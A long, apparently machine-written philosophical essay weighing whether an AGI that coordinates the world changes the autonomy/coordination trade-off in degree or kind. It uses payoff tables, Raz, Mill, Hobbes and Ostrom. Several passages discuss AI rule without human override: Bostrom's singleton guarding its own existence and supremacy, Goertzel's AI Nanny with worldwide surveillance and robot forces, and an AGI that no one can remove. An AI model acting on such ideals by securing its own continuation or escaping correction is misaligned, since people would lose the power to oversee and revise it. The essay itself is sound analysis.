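# Would delegating global coordination to an AGI change the trade-off between autonomy and coordination in degree or in kind?

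## What is traded when an AGI coordinates the world

Global coordination by an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of government in which an AI system sets and enforces limits on what people, firms and states may do. AGI here means an AI system that can plan, negotiate and administer at least as well as the best human institutions. The limits would be familiar ones, such as emissions caps, fishing quotas and rules that protect habitats. People already tolerate these because the alternative is a hotter climate or a sea without fish.

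On the continuity view, an AGI that ran limits such as fishing quotas worldwide would only extend the existing bargain, with people giving up somewhat more autonomy for much more coordination. On the discontinuity view, the bargain would differ in kind, and the reasons that justify an ordinary fishing quota would not justify one set by an AGI. Since both views are about an exchange, this section starts with what people would give up and what they would get.

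### Why agreement is not enough

An externality is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people who had no part in choosing it, such as smoke that drifts into a neighbour's garden. In a 1986 paper, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are the norm wherever information is imperfect and markets are incomplete. Krier, a Google DeepMind policy researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites this paper in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

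Coordination, in this debate, means getting many parties to keep limits that benefit them all but that each would gain by breaking. This is hard because a party can gain from an action that harms the group. Suppose each of 100 countries or firms gains 10 by emitting, and each emission makes every party, including the emitter, lose 0.2. The emitter gains 9.8 on balance, while the other 99 lose 19.8 between them, which is the externality. Each party therefore has a reason to emit, even though each emission leaves the parties 10 worse off in total.

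What one party ends up with depends on its own choice and on how many others emit:

| | No other party emits | 49 others emit | All 99 others emit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 0 | −9.8 | −19.8 |
| It emits | 9.8 | 0 | −10 |

Each party ends up 9.8 better off by emitting than by abstaining, whatever the others do. If all 100 emit for this reason, each ends at 10 − (100 × 0.2) = −10, whereas each would end at 0 if none emitted.

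Whether the trap arises depends on the private gain from emitting (*b*), the harm one emission does to each party (*c*) and the number of parties (*N*). A party gains by emitting whenever *b* is larger than *c*. But universal emission leaves everyone worse off than if nobody emitted only when *Nc* is larger than *b*, which with these figures takes more than 50 parties. With 40, universal emission would leave each party at plus 2, and they wouldn't need a coordinator.

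Suppose the 100 parties sign a treaty to abstain, and all of them intend to keep it. Signing doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If the others keep their word, a party gets 0 by keeping its own and 9.8 by breaking it. If all the others break theirs, a party that keeps its word gets −19.8, the worst payoff in the table. A penalty makes keeping the treaty the better choice if its expected size exceeds 9.8, so a fine of 20 is enough if inspectors catch more than 49 percent of violators.

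Enforcing the treaty only on those who signed it can leave them barely better off than if everyone emitted. Suppose 51 parties sign and don't emit, while 49 stay outside and do. Each signatory ends at −9.8, compared with −10 if everyone emits, and each outsider ends at +0.2. Every party would therefore rather be an outsider. An enforcer that brings all 100 parties to zero may have to constrain some that never accepted it, and coordination then starts to reduce autonomy.

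The example is harsher than real life because it has only one round. People who fish the same bay for decades can watch one another and remember who cheated. Krier cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that successfully govern fisheries and forests through their own local rules. So the example shows what a coordinator would be for when watching and remembering fail, not that cooperation always needs a ruler. Such failure is more likely among a hundred parties spread around the world than in one village.

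### Personal autonomy and collective self-government

Personal autonomy is the ability to direct one's own life among adequate options, free of coercion and manipulation. The definition comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described the autonomous person in *The Morality of Freedom* as part author of their own life. Burra (2016) sets out Raz's three conditions for autonomy in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*.

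Raz sets three conditions for autonomy. First, a person must have the mental capacity to reason, to plan, and to be aware of themselves to some degree. Second, they need an adequate range of options, which must include large matters such as careers and friends as well as small ones, and must not force every choice to serve survival. Raz illustrates this with two invented characters who lack autonomy: the Man in the Pit, who can choose only among trivialities, and the Hounded Woman, whose choices have enormous consequences but who can think only about staying alive. Third, the person must be independent, meaning that nobody coerces or manipulates them. A rockfall and a kidnapper might leave someone with exactly the same options, but for Raz there is a moral difference because only the kidnapper subjects that person's will to his own.

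An emissions cap looks mild by these tests, because it leaves mental capacities alone and takes away one option among many. It is coercive, but Raz did not think that all coercion insults a person's autonomy. As Burra reports, Raz exempted coercion by an ideal liberal state whose public morality is committed to protecting autonomy. This exemption depends on the character of whoever does the coercing, and a fair part of the disagreement between the two views is over whether an AGI could qualify for it.

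It is safer to assume that even good limits on harmful acts take away some autonomy worth having. Raz held that the option to do wrong adds nothing to the value of an autonomous life, which implies that if emitting wrongs other people, a ban takes away nothing of value. That probably goes too far. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds his claim about bad options too strong, and Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects to have an adequate range. Besides, most acts with externalities, such as driving to work, are nothing like cruelty.

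Wall also describes a case that fits a benevolent coordinator rather well. A person always gets what they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it, but never has any control over whether they get it. Wall thinks this life suits the person but still lacks something, because they cannot shape it. If that is right, an AGI that gave everyone what they wanted could still leave people with less autonomy than they had before.

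If people freely voted an AGI into office, they would have made an autonomous choice, but it would remain an open question whether they then lived autonomous lives. Wall distinguishes choosing a life autonomously from continuing to live it autonomously, and holds that the latter is what matters for well-being. People can make binding commitments and still live autonomously. An egalitarian marriage, for example, closes off some options but leaves the partners plenty of others. But there are limits to what a person can sign away and still lead an autonomous life.

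Unlike personal autonomy, collective self-government is something people exercise together, by making, contesting and revising the rules they live under. One can increase while the other decreases. If a fishing town votes to cut each boat's catch by a third, every skipper loses an option, including those who voted for the cut. But the town has governed itself, and it can vote again next year if the cut turns out to be too deep. If an outside governor imposed the same cut by decree, each skipper's catch would fall by the same amount without the town having made the decision.

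A majority can also exercise collective self-government in a way that reduces personal autonomy, for example by voting to outlaw a minority's religion. An efficient outside governor might repeal that law and immediately widen everyone's options. Treating autonomy as a single quantity would obscure these opposing effects. Under an AGI coordinator, the two kinds of autonomy could diverge sharply, with personal options growing while humans lose control over rule-making.

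### Four roles

How much of either kind of autonomy people would give up depends on the role they gave the AGI. As an adviser, it would work out the table above, forecast the damage and perhaps draft the treaty, but the parties could reject its advice. Advice may correct mistakes about the numbers, but nobody in the example is mistaken, so each party would still gain 9.8 by emitting.

As a mediator, an AGI would carry offers between the parties and find terms that all of them accept. Krier's essay describes a decentralised version. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle matters by private deal. It usually isn't easy, because people have to find one another, negotiate and then enforce the result. Krier proposes giving each person an AI agent that bargains on their behalf. If the residents' agents set a higher price for diesel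 fumes on a street where an asthmatic child lives, a delivery truck's agent either pays the residents or takes another route, without any official having to impose a ban.

Suppose, in the emissions example, that only one party wants to emit. If the others have a right to clean air, it must offer them at least 19.8 for something worth 9.8 to it, so there is no deal. If it has a right to emit, the other 99 can pay it any sum between 9.8 and 19.8 to stop. The air stays clean either way, but the emitter ends up richer if it starts with the right. Krier says bargaining cannot settle who starts with which right, and calls this a constitutional choice that belongs to democratic politics. He also says deals need an enforcer. If the trucking company refuses to pay, a court has to make it. A state can supply that court within its borders, but between states there is often no court with the power to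 compel, so a mediator working at world scale would face the same problem as the adviser, which is that a party still gains 9.8 by emitting.

An administrator under a revocable mandate closes that gap. A mandate is the set of matters a delegate is authorised to decide. The AGI would set quotas, monitor emissions and impose penalties within its mandate, and the people or governments who appointed it could amend or end that mandate. They must be able to end it in practice as well as in law. A treaty clause that allows them to dismiss the AGI is of little use if nobody knows how to run the power grid without it.

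As final authority, the AGI would answer to no one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which he calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it by powers that include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. One of his examples is a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton need not be oppressive. It might enforce only certain background conditions, such as security, so subtly that its subjects hardly notice it from day to day. In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

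By this definition, a democratic world republic would also be a singleton, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its goals. An AGI that ran quotas for such a republic would still be an administrator as long as the republic could dismiss it. It would become the final authority once no human body could overrule or remove it.

The dispute is mainly about an AGI acting as administrator or final authority, since only in these roles can it hold a party to a limit that the party would rather break. Advice can also erode autonomy. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people who hand more and more decisions to a cleverer adviser may lose the skill of deciding, until overruling the adviser looks irrational. But following an adviser too readily is a different problem from being unable to refuse a ruler.

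### The question

Suppose an AGI, as administrator or as final authority, sets and enforces worldwide limits on acts that harm others. Do the reasons that justify such limits when states impose them still apply, with more autonomy given up and more coordination gained? Or does something about the AGI, such as its power, its not being human or the difficulty of removing it, stop them from applying?

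The question assumes that the AGI is well-meaning and competent. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) provides a way to state the first assumption formally. A delegate chooses for a principal according to an objective *U*, which may differ from the principal's welfare *W*, and the divergence between them is *D* = *U* − *W*. Delegates may appoint further delegates, as when voters choose governments, governments set up a treaty body, and the treaty body hands its work to an AGI. The divergence at the end of the chain is then the sum of the divergences at each link. Assuming a well-meaning AGI means assuming that this sum is zero, or close to it.

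This does not settle the matter in the AGI's favour, because Perrier's *W* depends on people's rights and institutions as well as on what they consume. Even a perfectly loyal delegate would therefore have to count lost autonomy as a loss. *W* also leaves out any claim people may have to rule themselves whether or not it makes them better off. Krook also assumes an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests. It places the whole species under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot. He adds the premise that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. That premise needs its own argument, because accepting it rules out any trade-off.

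The assumption is generous, since Bostrom's chief worry about a singleton is that it might be bad and make a whole civilisation go bad with it. That danger may well be the strongest practical reason against the scheme, but it would also be a reason against any world government, human or artificial, and focusing on it would shift the discussion from autonomy to catastrophe.

Existing AI systems are far from able to coordinate the world. Even where AI would only advise, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes its use to improve society's decisions as "not a mature area".

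## The argument that the difference is only one of scale

Nobody seems to have published a standard version of the continuity view. The version below is reconstructed from the work of writers who mostly defended one or two of its premises for their own purposes.

1. Society may limit acts that harm others.
2. Emitting carbon, destroying habitats and depleting shared resources are acts that harm others.
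3. Legitimate governments already limit these acts, at some cost in autonomy.
4. An AGI would impose limits of the same type, more widely and more effectively.
5. Who does the coordinating does not alter the type of exchange.

If all five premises are true, coordination by an AGI differs from ordinary politics only in how much autonomy people give up and how much coordination they get. Someone could accept every premise and still think people would give up too much autonomy for the coordination they get, just as people can accept that taxation is legitimate and still think their taxes are too high.

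The AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a mildly superhuman AGI that would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to build something more powerful safely. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he thinks armed gangs would take over if governments disappeared, and he puts the need for an AI Nanny in "the same broad category" as the need for government. He argues that Stone Age people could do without a government because there were few of them and their tools weren't very dangerous, and that people have managed without an AI Nanny so far for much the same reason.

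### What counts as harm

Premise 1 is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is never reason enough. But he thought harm to others was necessary to justify interference, not sufficient. Someone who wins a post in a competitive examination leaves the other candidates worse off, and Mill thought society should let the result stand. So to be legitimate, an emissions cap must both prevent harm to others and do more good than damage. An AGI's cap would have to pass the same test, so this requirement doesn't weaken the continuity view.

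Premise 2 is open to doubt. In the example with 100 parties, each emission harmed every party by 0.2, and anyone could trace the damage, but one person's drive in the country does nobody any measurable harm. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that someone who takes a gas-guzzling car out for fun on a Sunday may be breaking no moral duty, since global warming will be just as bad either way. But he also thought governments have a duty to act, which is enough for the continuity view.

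In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls the extreme form of this problem a "Type-2b vulnerability": a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. He illustrates it with an imaginary world in which greenhouse gases raise the temperature by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Real warming is milder but has the same structure. A legislature can limit total emissions and share out the allowance without having to show that any one driver hurt any one person.

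The totals are not in much doubt. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that humanity is transgressing seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how far people can disturb the climate and other natural systems without leaving safe conditions. They want governments to cap resource use directly, because a factory that becomes more efficient tends to produce more instead of using fewer resources. They also want developers to favour AI systems that work as tools over systems that act on their own. Their paper therefore supports premise 2, but they would probably not support premise 4.

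### Limits people already live with

Even a rule against harmful acts takes some freedom away from the people who obey it. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) gives the example of restrictions on carbon-emitting cars, which reduce drivers' negative freedom, or freedom from interference. He accepts this loss and thinks European environmental regulation has helped. Rules differ a good deal in how much freedom they take away and from whom.

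The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is a very gentle form of coercion because it makes emitting a particular tonne of carbon dioxide more expensive without forbidding it. The EU caps total emissions from power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. Each year operators must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emitted, and they can buy and sell allowances. Under a 2023 reform the cap shrinks by 4.3 percent of a baseline amount each year, and by 4.4 percent from 2028. An operator that falls short pays 100 euros per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowance, so cheating costs more than complying if the authorities detect it. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level, though this was partly due to subsidies for wind and solar power.

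Habitat laws can be much blunter. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars federal agencies from jeopardising a listed species or destroying its critical habitat. In 1978 the Supreme Court used the Act to stop the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because its reservoir would have flooded the only known home of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The dam was nearly finished, and Congress had already spent more than 100 million dollars on it. The following year the dam's supporters got Congress to exempt it from the Act, and the reservoir flooded the valley.

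A fishing quota can limit how much people catch but give them more freedom over when they fish. Until 1995, regulators limited the total halibut catch off Alaska but not each boat's catch, so every crew raced to land as much as it could before the fleet reached the limit. In the main fishing areas the season shrank to two or three openings of about a day each, and crews went out whatever the weather. Regulators then gave boat owners tradable shares of the total, based on their past catches, and the season grew to about eight months. A skipper with a share can't catch more than it allows, but can choose when to go. A newcomer without a share has to buy one, so the gain in freedom went mostly to people already in the business.

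All three limits apply within a state or a union of states, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, covers the world. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. To prevent countries from doing better by staying out, the treaty barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them switch. Once the big producers had joined, staying out meant losing access to the chemicals, which was worse than joining.

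The protocol can also bind countries to tighter controls they voted against. If members can't reach consensus on tightening the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can do it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. A country that can't accept this may withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound by the controls for four years.

Some global arrangements spread the burden less evenly. The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as "in some sense supersovereign" over smaller countries, while more powerful ones can ignore it. A continuity theorist could say that an AGI would at least treat powerful and weak countries alike. Premise 3 still seems to hold, and the ozone treaty makes it hard to argue that limits change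 in kind as soon as they become worldwide.

### From Hobbes to the AI Nanny

Even if governments can do all this, one reason to want an AGI to do it is that human enforcement is slow and patchy. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to stop producing, had been rising since about 2012. A year later a research team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. An AGI that continuously monitored air samples and factory records might have found the source within weeks. The modest version of premise 4 is that an AGI could enforce agreements faster and more consistently than people do. The more ambitious version, which has a long history, is that some problems can't be solved without a single enforcer.

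Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a common power that people fear, anyone who keeps an agreement first risks being cheated by the others, so "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The treaty among 100 emitters fails for this reason. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand their right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, who promises nothing in return and punishes whoever breaks the peace.

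*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) applied the same reasoning to pollution and resources. Hardin observed that a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream often can't see why he has no right to muddy the water flowing past. Appeals to conscience won't fix this, in his view, because they reward people who have none. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", with taxes as one model. People grumble about taxes, but they accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour the selfish. He denied that such coercion always reduces freedom, since he thought laws against bank robbery made mankind freer even though they restrict the robber.

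Hardin's phrase requires that at least most of the people under the coercion agree to it, though it is often treated as a licence for a strong central authority. He also thought the officials who applied the rules would be especially liable to corruption, and he called for feedback to keep them honest. An AGI that nobody had chosen and nobody could correct would coerce people without either safeguard.

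Ostrom's evidence is the main reason to doubt that Hobbes and Hardin described the choices correctly. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who had managed shared resources for a long time without selling them off or submitting to an outside ruler. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have regulated their common pastures since at least 1483. A 1517 rule barred each villager from sending more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter, and an official they elected could fine offenders.

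At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error they settled on a rota. Each September they drew lots for a list of named fishing sites, and then each boat moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. Everyone got a turn at the good places. Anyone who cheated had to use a spot on a day when it belonged to somebody else, who would be there to object. The fishers did their own monitoring because each had a reason to protect his turn.

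Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested Hobbes's remark about the sword in a laboratory. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), they had groups of eight people draw money from a shared pool that shrank in value when they took too much. Groups whose members could punish one another but couldn't talk spent much of their gains on punishment. Groups that could talk did far better, and those that talked and then chose their own system of penalties came close to the best possible result. Penalties can help, but in these experiments it mattered a lot whether the people subject to them had chosen them.

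The usual reply is that global problems involve far more people. Eight people can talk in a room, and 100 fishers can see who is sitting on which spot, but the atmosphere has about eight billion users, most of whom will never meet. Ostrom accepted much of this. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues listed obstacles to applying local lessons to global problems, including the number of participants, their cultural differences and the fact that international agreements bind only the states that consent. They added that people have only one globe to experiment with, whereas villagers who ruin their pasture can move. She later argued for acting on climate change at many levels at once, with cities and regions starting before any global deal. That may reduce emissions, but nobody has shown that it can reduce them enough.

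The reply shows that success in a Swiss village is weak evidence about the climate. It doesn't show that the climate needs a single ruler, because the Montreal Protocol dealt with a global problem by treaty. That problem was easier than climate change, since a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and had substitutes within reach, while nearly every business uses energy. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* warns that if only 80 percent of countries restrict emissions, carbon-intensive industries can move to the other 20 percent. But it also says that cheap solar panels have since removed much of the danger from climate change. If so, some coordination problems can shrink without a ruler, because causing harm becomes less profitable.

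In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states can't reliably prevent every small group from acting illegally, there is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, a few of them apocalyptic. He hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

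Bostrom's argument about sovereignty fits the view that the difference is only one of scale. He writes that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. Autonomy keeps its value in this argument, but the harm that coordination would prevent is large enough to outweigh it. In his essay on the singleton, Bostrom also points to a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, which would lead to a single world order if it continued. Someone who thinks the difference is one of scale can present an AGI as one more step in that trend. I don't think the trend supports much, though, because many of its steps were conquests, and a step that people took by force is little evidence of what they could justify to one another.

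In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argues for an AGI ruler by ruling out the alternatives. New technologies are giving small groups the power to do enormous damage. Some scholars respond that states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. But the same spread of power is weakening states' ability to enforce the law at all, so Torres sees only one plausible solution, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". This is Hobbes's argument for a sovereign, with a superintelligence in that role. The argument concerns weapons and doesn't carry over easily to emissions or habitats, since detecting a coal plant takes much less surveillance than detecting someone making a biological weapon.

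Goertzel's AI Nanny is a detailed example of such a ruler. It would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He calls the number arbitrary, but at 25 years to a generation, eight generations would live under the Nanny. In a 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would hold back more powerful machines forever.

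Goertzel admits that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misinterpret even its instruction to stay open to correction. He defends the idea because he thinks the alternatives are worse and a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the second point, because they think a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. Their objection matters a great deal for whether to try building a Nanny, but much less for the question here, which assumes the AGI is well-meaning.

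The phrase "of the same type" is another weak spot in premise 4. Coeckelbergh imagines a "Green Leviathan", an AI that governs the earth to deal with climate change. It might forbid things, as a government does, but it might also nudge people by arranging their choices so that they tend to take the green option without a ban. He objects that nudging bypasses a person's own reasoning. On Raz's account of autonomy, manipulation of this kind would damage a person's independence even if it left every option open. So the continuity view has to assume that the AGI works through public rules and penalties. Human governments nudge too, but the case for a measure such as a fishing quota doesn't depend on skippers being unaware of it.

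### Putting a price on autonomy

The emissions example can show what the continuity view claims, and what it leaves out. Suppose that living under the limit costs each party an amount of autonomy *a*, in the same units as the other payoffs. (Krook, who holds that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, would refuse to pick a number.) If all *N* parties emit, each ends at 10 − 0.2*N*. If an enforcer stops all of them, each ends at −*a*. The limit is worth having if −*a* is greater than 10 − 0.2*N*, which is the same as

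*a* < 0.2*N* − 10.

| Number of parties | Payoff to each if all emit | The limit is worth having if *a* is |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | below −2 |
| 100 | −10 | below 10 |
| 1,000 | −190 | below 190 |

With 40 parties, the limit is worth having only if it increases autonomy, as the halibut shares did for some skippers. It is worth having with 1,000 parties even if the loss of autonomy is 19 times the most that 100 parties should accept.

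The formula also shows why a coordinator with worldwide reach is appealing. Suppose a regional authority can bind only 100 of the world's 1,000 emitters. The other 900 will still do 180 in damage to everyone, whatever the region does. Each party in the region gives up a gain of 10 and avoids damage of 20, for a net gain of 10 before counting *a*. If the authority could bind all 1,000, each party's net gain would be 190. Someone who puts the loss of autonomy at 15 should therefore reject the regional authority and welcome the global one.

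Ostrom's evidence changes this calculation, because an AGI has to be compared with what the parties could achieve by governing themselves. The better they are at that, the less autonomy it is worth giving up to an AGI. Suppose that 80 of 100 parties would abstain under an arrangement of their own. The abstainers would end at −4 and the 20 emitters at 6, for an average of −2. An AGI that stopped the last 20 would then improve the average by only 2, not 10, so it would be worth having only if the further loss of autonomy, beyond what the parties had already given up under their own arrangement, came to less than 2.

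The loss of autonomy might also grow with the number of parties. A vote counts for less among 1,000 than among 100, so people may have less control over a global rule than over a regional one even if humans make both. If each additional party adds 0.2 or more to everyone's *a*, the benefit of a larger coordinator never exceeds the loss of autonomy. This objection would apply equally to a world parliament, so it doesn't depend on the coordinator being a machine.

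The formula has no term for who enforces the limit. A town council, a treaty body and an AGI that impose the same cap all get the same *a*. The calculation therefore assumes premise 5 and can't support it. Dropping the assumption means splitting *a* into the loss of the option and the loss from being under this particular ruler. If the first loss is 5 and being under an elected council adds 2, the total is 7, and the limit is worth having with 100 parties. If being under an AGI adds 200 instead, the total is 205, and the limit isn't worth having even with 1,000. A continuity theorist could reply that 205 is still only a number, and that a larger loss is a difference of degree.

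Hobbes is the firmest supporter of premise 5. He thought a sovereign had the same power whether it was a monarch or an assembly, and that forms of government differed only in how well they produced peace. Goertzel goes further and suggests that an artificial ruler might be safer, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. The philosopher Morgan Luck has argued that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Bostrom's category of the singleton includes both a world republic and a machine, but this doesn't support the premise, because he groups them by what they can do and does not claim that living under one would be like living under the other.

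Bostrom identifies a drawback that any world ruler would bring. When one state among many is badly run, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these checks would work. The damage comes from having a single ruler, whether a human world government or an AGI, so the point fits the continuity view rather well.

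Some of the same people who supply the other premises also give reasons to doubt premise 5. Hardin wanted coercion that the people affected had agreed to. Mill thought the strongest reason to limit government help, as distinct from restraint, was the evil of adding needlessly to the government's power, and that evil depends on the ruler rather than the particular rule. In all four real cases, people kept a way to change the arrangement or leave it. European lawmakers can rewrite the emissions rules, and American lawmakers can rewrite the halibut rules. Congress overrode the Endangered Species Act for the Tellico Dam, and a country can withdraw from the Montreal Protocol. These cases show people tolerating limits under a ruler they can overrule, which is poor evidence of how much harm the same limits would do under a ruler they can't. Premise 5 is therefore easier to believe of an AGI that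 administers quotas under a mandate people can really revoke than of one that has become the final authority.

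## What would make it a difference of kind

People can agree about everything an AGI coordinator would do and still disagree about whether it differs in kind from a government, because "kind" is vague. A skater would call ice and water different kinds of thing, though a chemist would not. In this dispute, a difference counts as one of kind only if it stops the usual reasons for a limit from applying.

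Delegating global coordination to an AGI could change the trade-off in kind in at least three ways. People might lose something that no amount of coordination makes up for (the value test). The same limit on their autonomy might come from a different type of relation between ruler and ruled (the relation test). Or people might give up the power to make and revise bargains between autonomy and coordination, rather than just one more option (the level test). An AGI could meet one of these tests without meeting the others.

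### A steep price is still a price

A loss of autonomy that grows faster and faster doesn't meet any of the tests by itself. Suppose each party loses 5*x*² in autonomy, where *x* is the tightness of the constraint needed to stop all emissions. In the emissions example, stopping them is worth 0.2*N* − 10 to each of *N* parties. The constraint is worth having if 5*x*² is less than 0.2*N* − 10, which means *N* must be greater than 25*x*² + 50.

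| Tightness (*x*) | Loss of autonomy | Worth having if the number of parties is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75 |
| 2 | 20 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | 450 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,550 |

Doubling the constraint quadruples the loss, and making it ten times as tight multiplies the loss by a hundred. But 3,000 parties should still accept the tighter constraint. A steeper curve would only increase the numbers in the last column.

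This assumes that the benefit can keep growing, but it may not, because an AGI can't prevent more harm than there is. Suppose the first global problem it solves is worth 10, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total never reaches 20. No amount of coordination could then make up for a loss of autonomy worth 25, even though that loss is finite. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make the general point that one good can be better than any quantity of another without being infinitely better, if extra units of the lesser good add less and less value.

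So someone can use the value test without claiming that autonomy is sacred. But they have to argue that the loss is above the ceiling, which would be very high if the AGI prevented the kind of devastation that worries Bostrom.

### Losses that nothing makes up for

The most extreme version of the value test is a lexical ranking, which orders options the way a dictionary orders words. Knutsson (2016) explains it with pairs of numbers. If the first number stands for autonomy and the second for coordination, (10, 0) beats (9, 1,000,000), because 10 is more than 9 and the second number matters only when the first numbers tie. James Griffin called this "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

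Ranking autonomy lexically above coordination, so that no gain in coordination could justify any loss of autonomy, would rule out an AGI coordinator. It would also rule out fishing quotas, which take away a little autonomy but which both sides of the debate accept. The discontinuity view therefore needs a criterion that permits fishing quotas but rules out an AGI coordinator.

A threshold might make the difference one of kind. Above some minimum level of autonomy, people can trade autonomy for coordination in the usual way, but no gain justifies going below it. If the minimum is 5 units, people might reasonably go from 10 to 6 in return for a stable climate, but they shouldn't go from 6 to 4 for anything. This differs from a sudden jump in harm below 5, even one of 200 units, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh that harm.

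Anyone who proposes a minimum has to explain why it belongs at that level. Knutsson describes how the philosopher Justin Klocksiem tries to do this for suffering. Klocksiem thinks that mere discomfort turns into pain at a certain level, and that enough pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. Raz's adequate range of options is a natural minimum for personal autonomy, but a minimum of collective self-government is a better candidate here. A well-meaning AGI could leave everyone with a wide choice of careers, friends and places to live, so it needn't take anyone below Raz's minimum.

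John Rawls proposed something close to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He gave lexical priority to a short list of basic liberties, which includes the right to vote but not the right to catch unlimited halibut. A society can't trade these liberties for wealth, but it can restrict them to protect liberty itself. An AGI that permanently replaced elections would violate that priority if its only benefit were prosperity. It is less clear whether it would do so if it prevented a collapse that would destroy everyone's liberties. Rawls also applied the priority only in reasonably favourable conditions, and doubted that a lexical ranking could be strictly correct in general.

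Krook's premise that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy relies on the value test. On its strictest reading, the premise has the same problem as the lexical ranking, because it would rule out the fishing quota. His argument would be stronger if the premise applied only to losses of autonomy beyond some threshold.

Raz offers a different reason to doubt that autonomy can be weighed against other goods. He calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement in the legal career would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Some philosophers reply that the person just doesn't know which career is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter.

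If self-government and coordination are incommensurable, there is no correct number for the loss of autonomy, and the continuity view can't settle the question by arithmetic. But this gives the discontinuity view little support. Boot (2017) reports that Raz thought incommensurability was pervasive but did not prevent people from choosing justifiably. If it is pervasive, it probably affects the fishing quota too, and so wouldn't distinguish the AGI case. And if neither option is better, people who choose the AGI aren't making a mistake.

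Raz's example of a spouse shows how this differs from a lexical ranking. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. But he didn't think companionship was worth more than money, or that people who take the money act against reason. In his view, they have chosen a life without that kind of relationship. A defender of self-government could argue that citizens who would name a price for their votes have likewise stopped being citizens in the full sense. This would explain why the offer is insulting, but it wouldn't show that accepting it is wrong.

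### The same limit from a different ruler

The relation test requires keeping the limit the same while changing who sets it, as when the fishing town's cut came by decree instead of by vote. Suppose a factory pays a fine for every tonne it emits above its limit, and an AGI has set both the limit and the fine exactly where an elected parliament would have.

Many differences in relation don't matter. A town has the same reasons to limit smoke from its power station whether it buys its electricity from a cooperative or a private company. Likewise, a change of ruler matters only if the case for a limit depended on who the ruler was.

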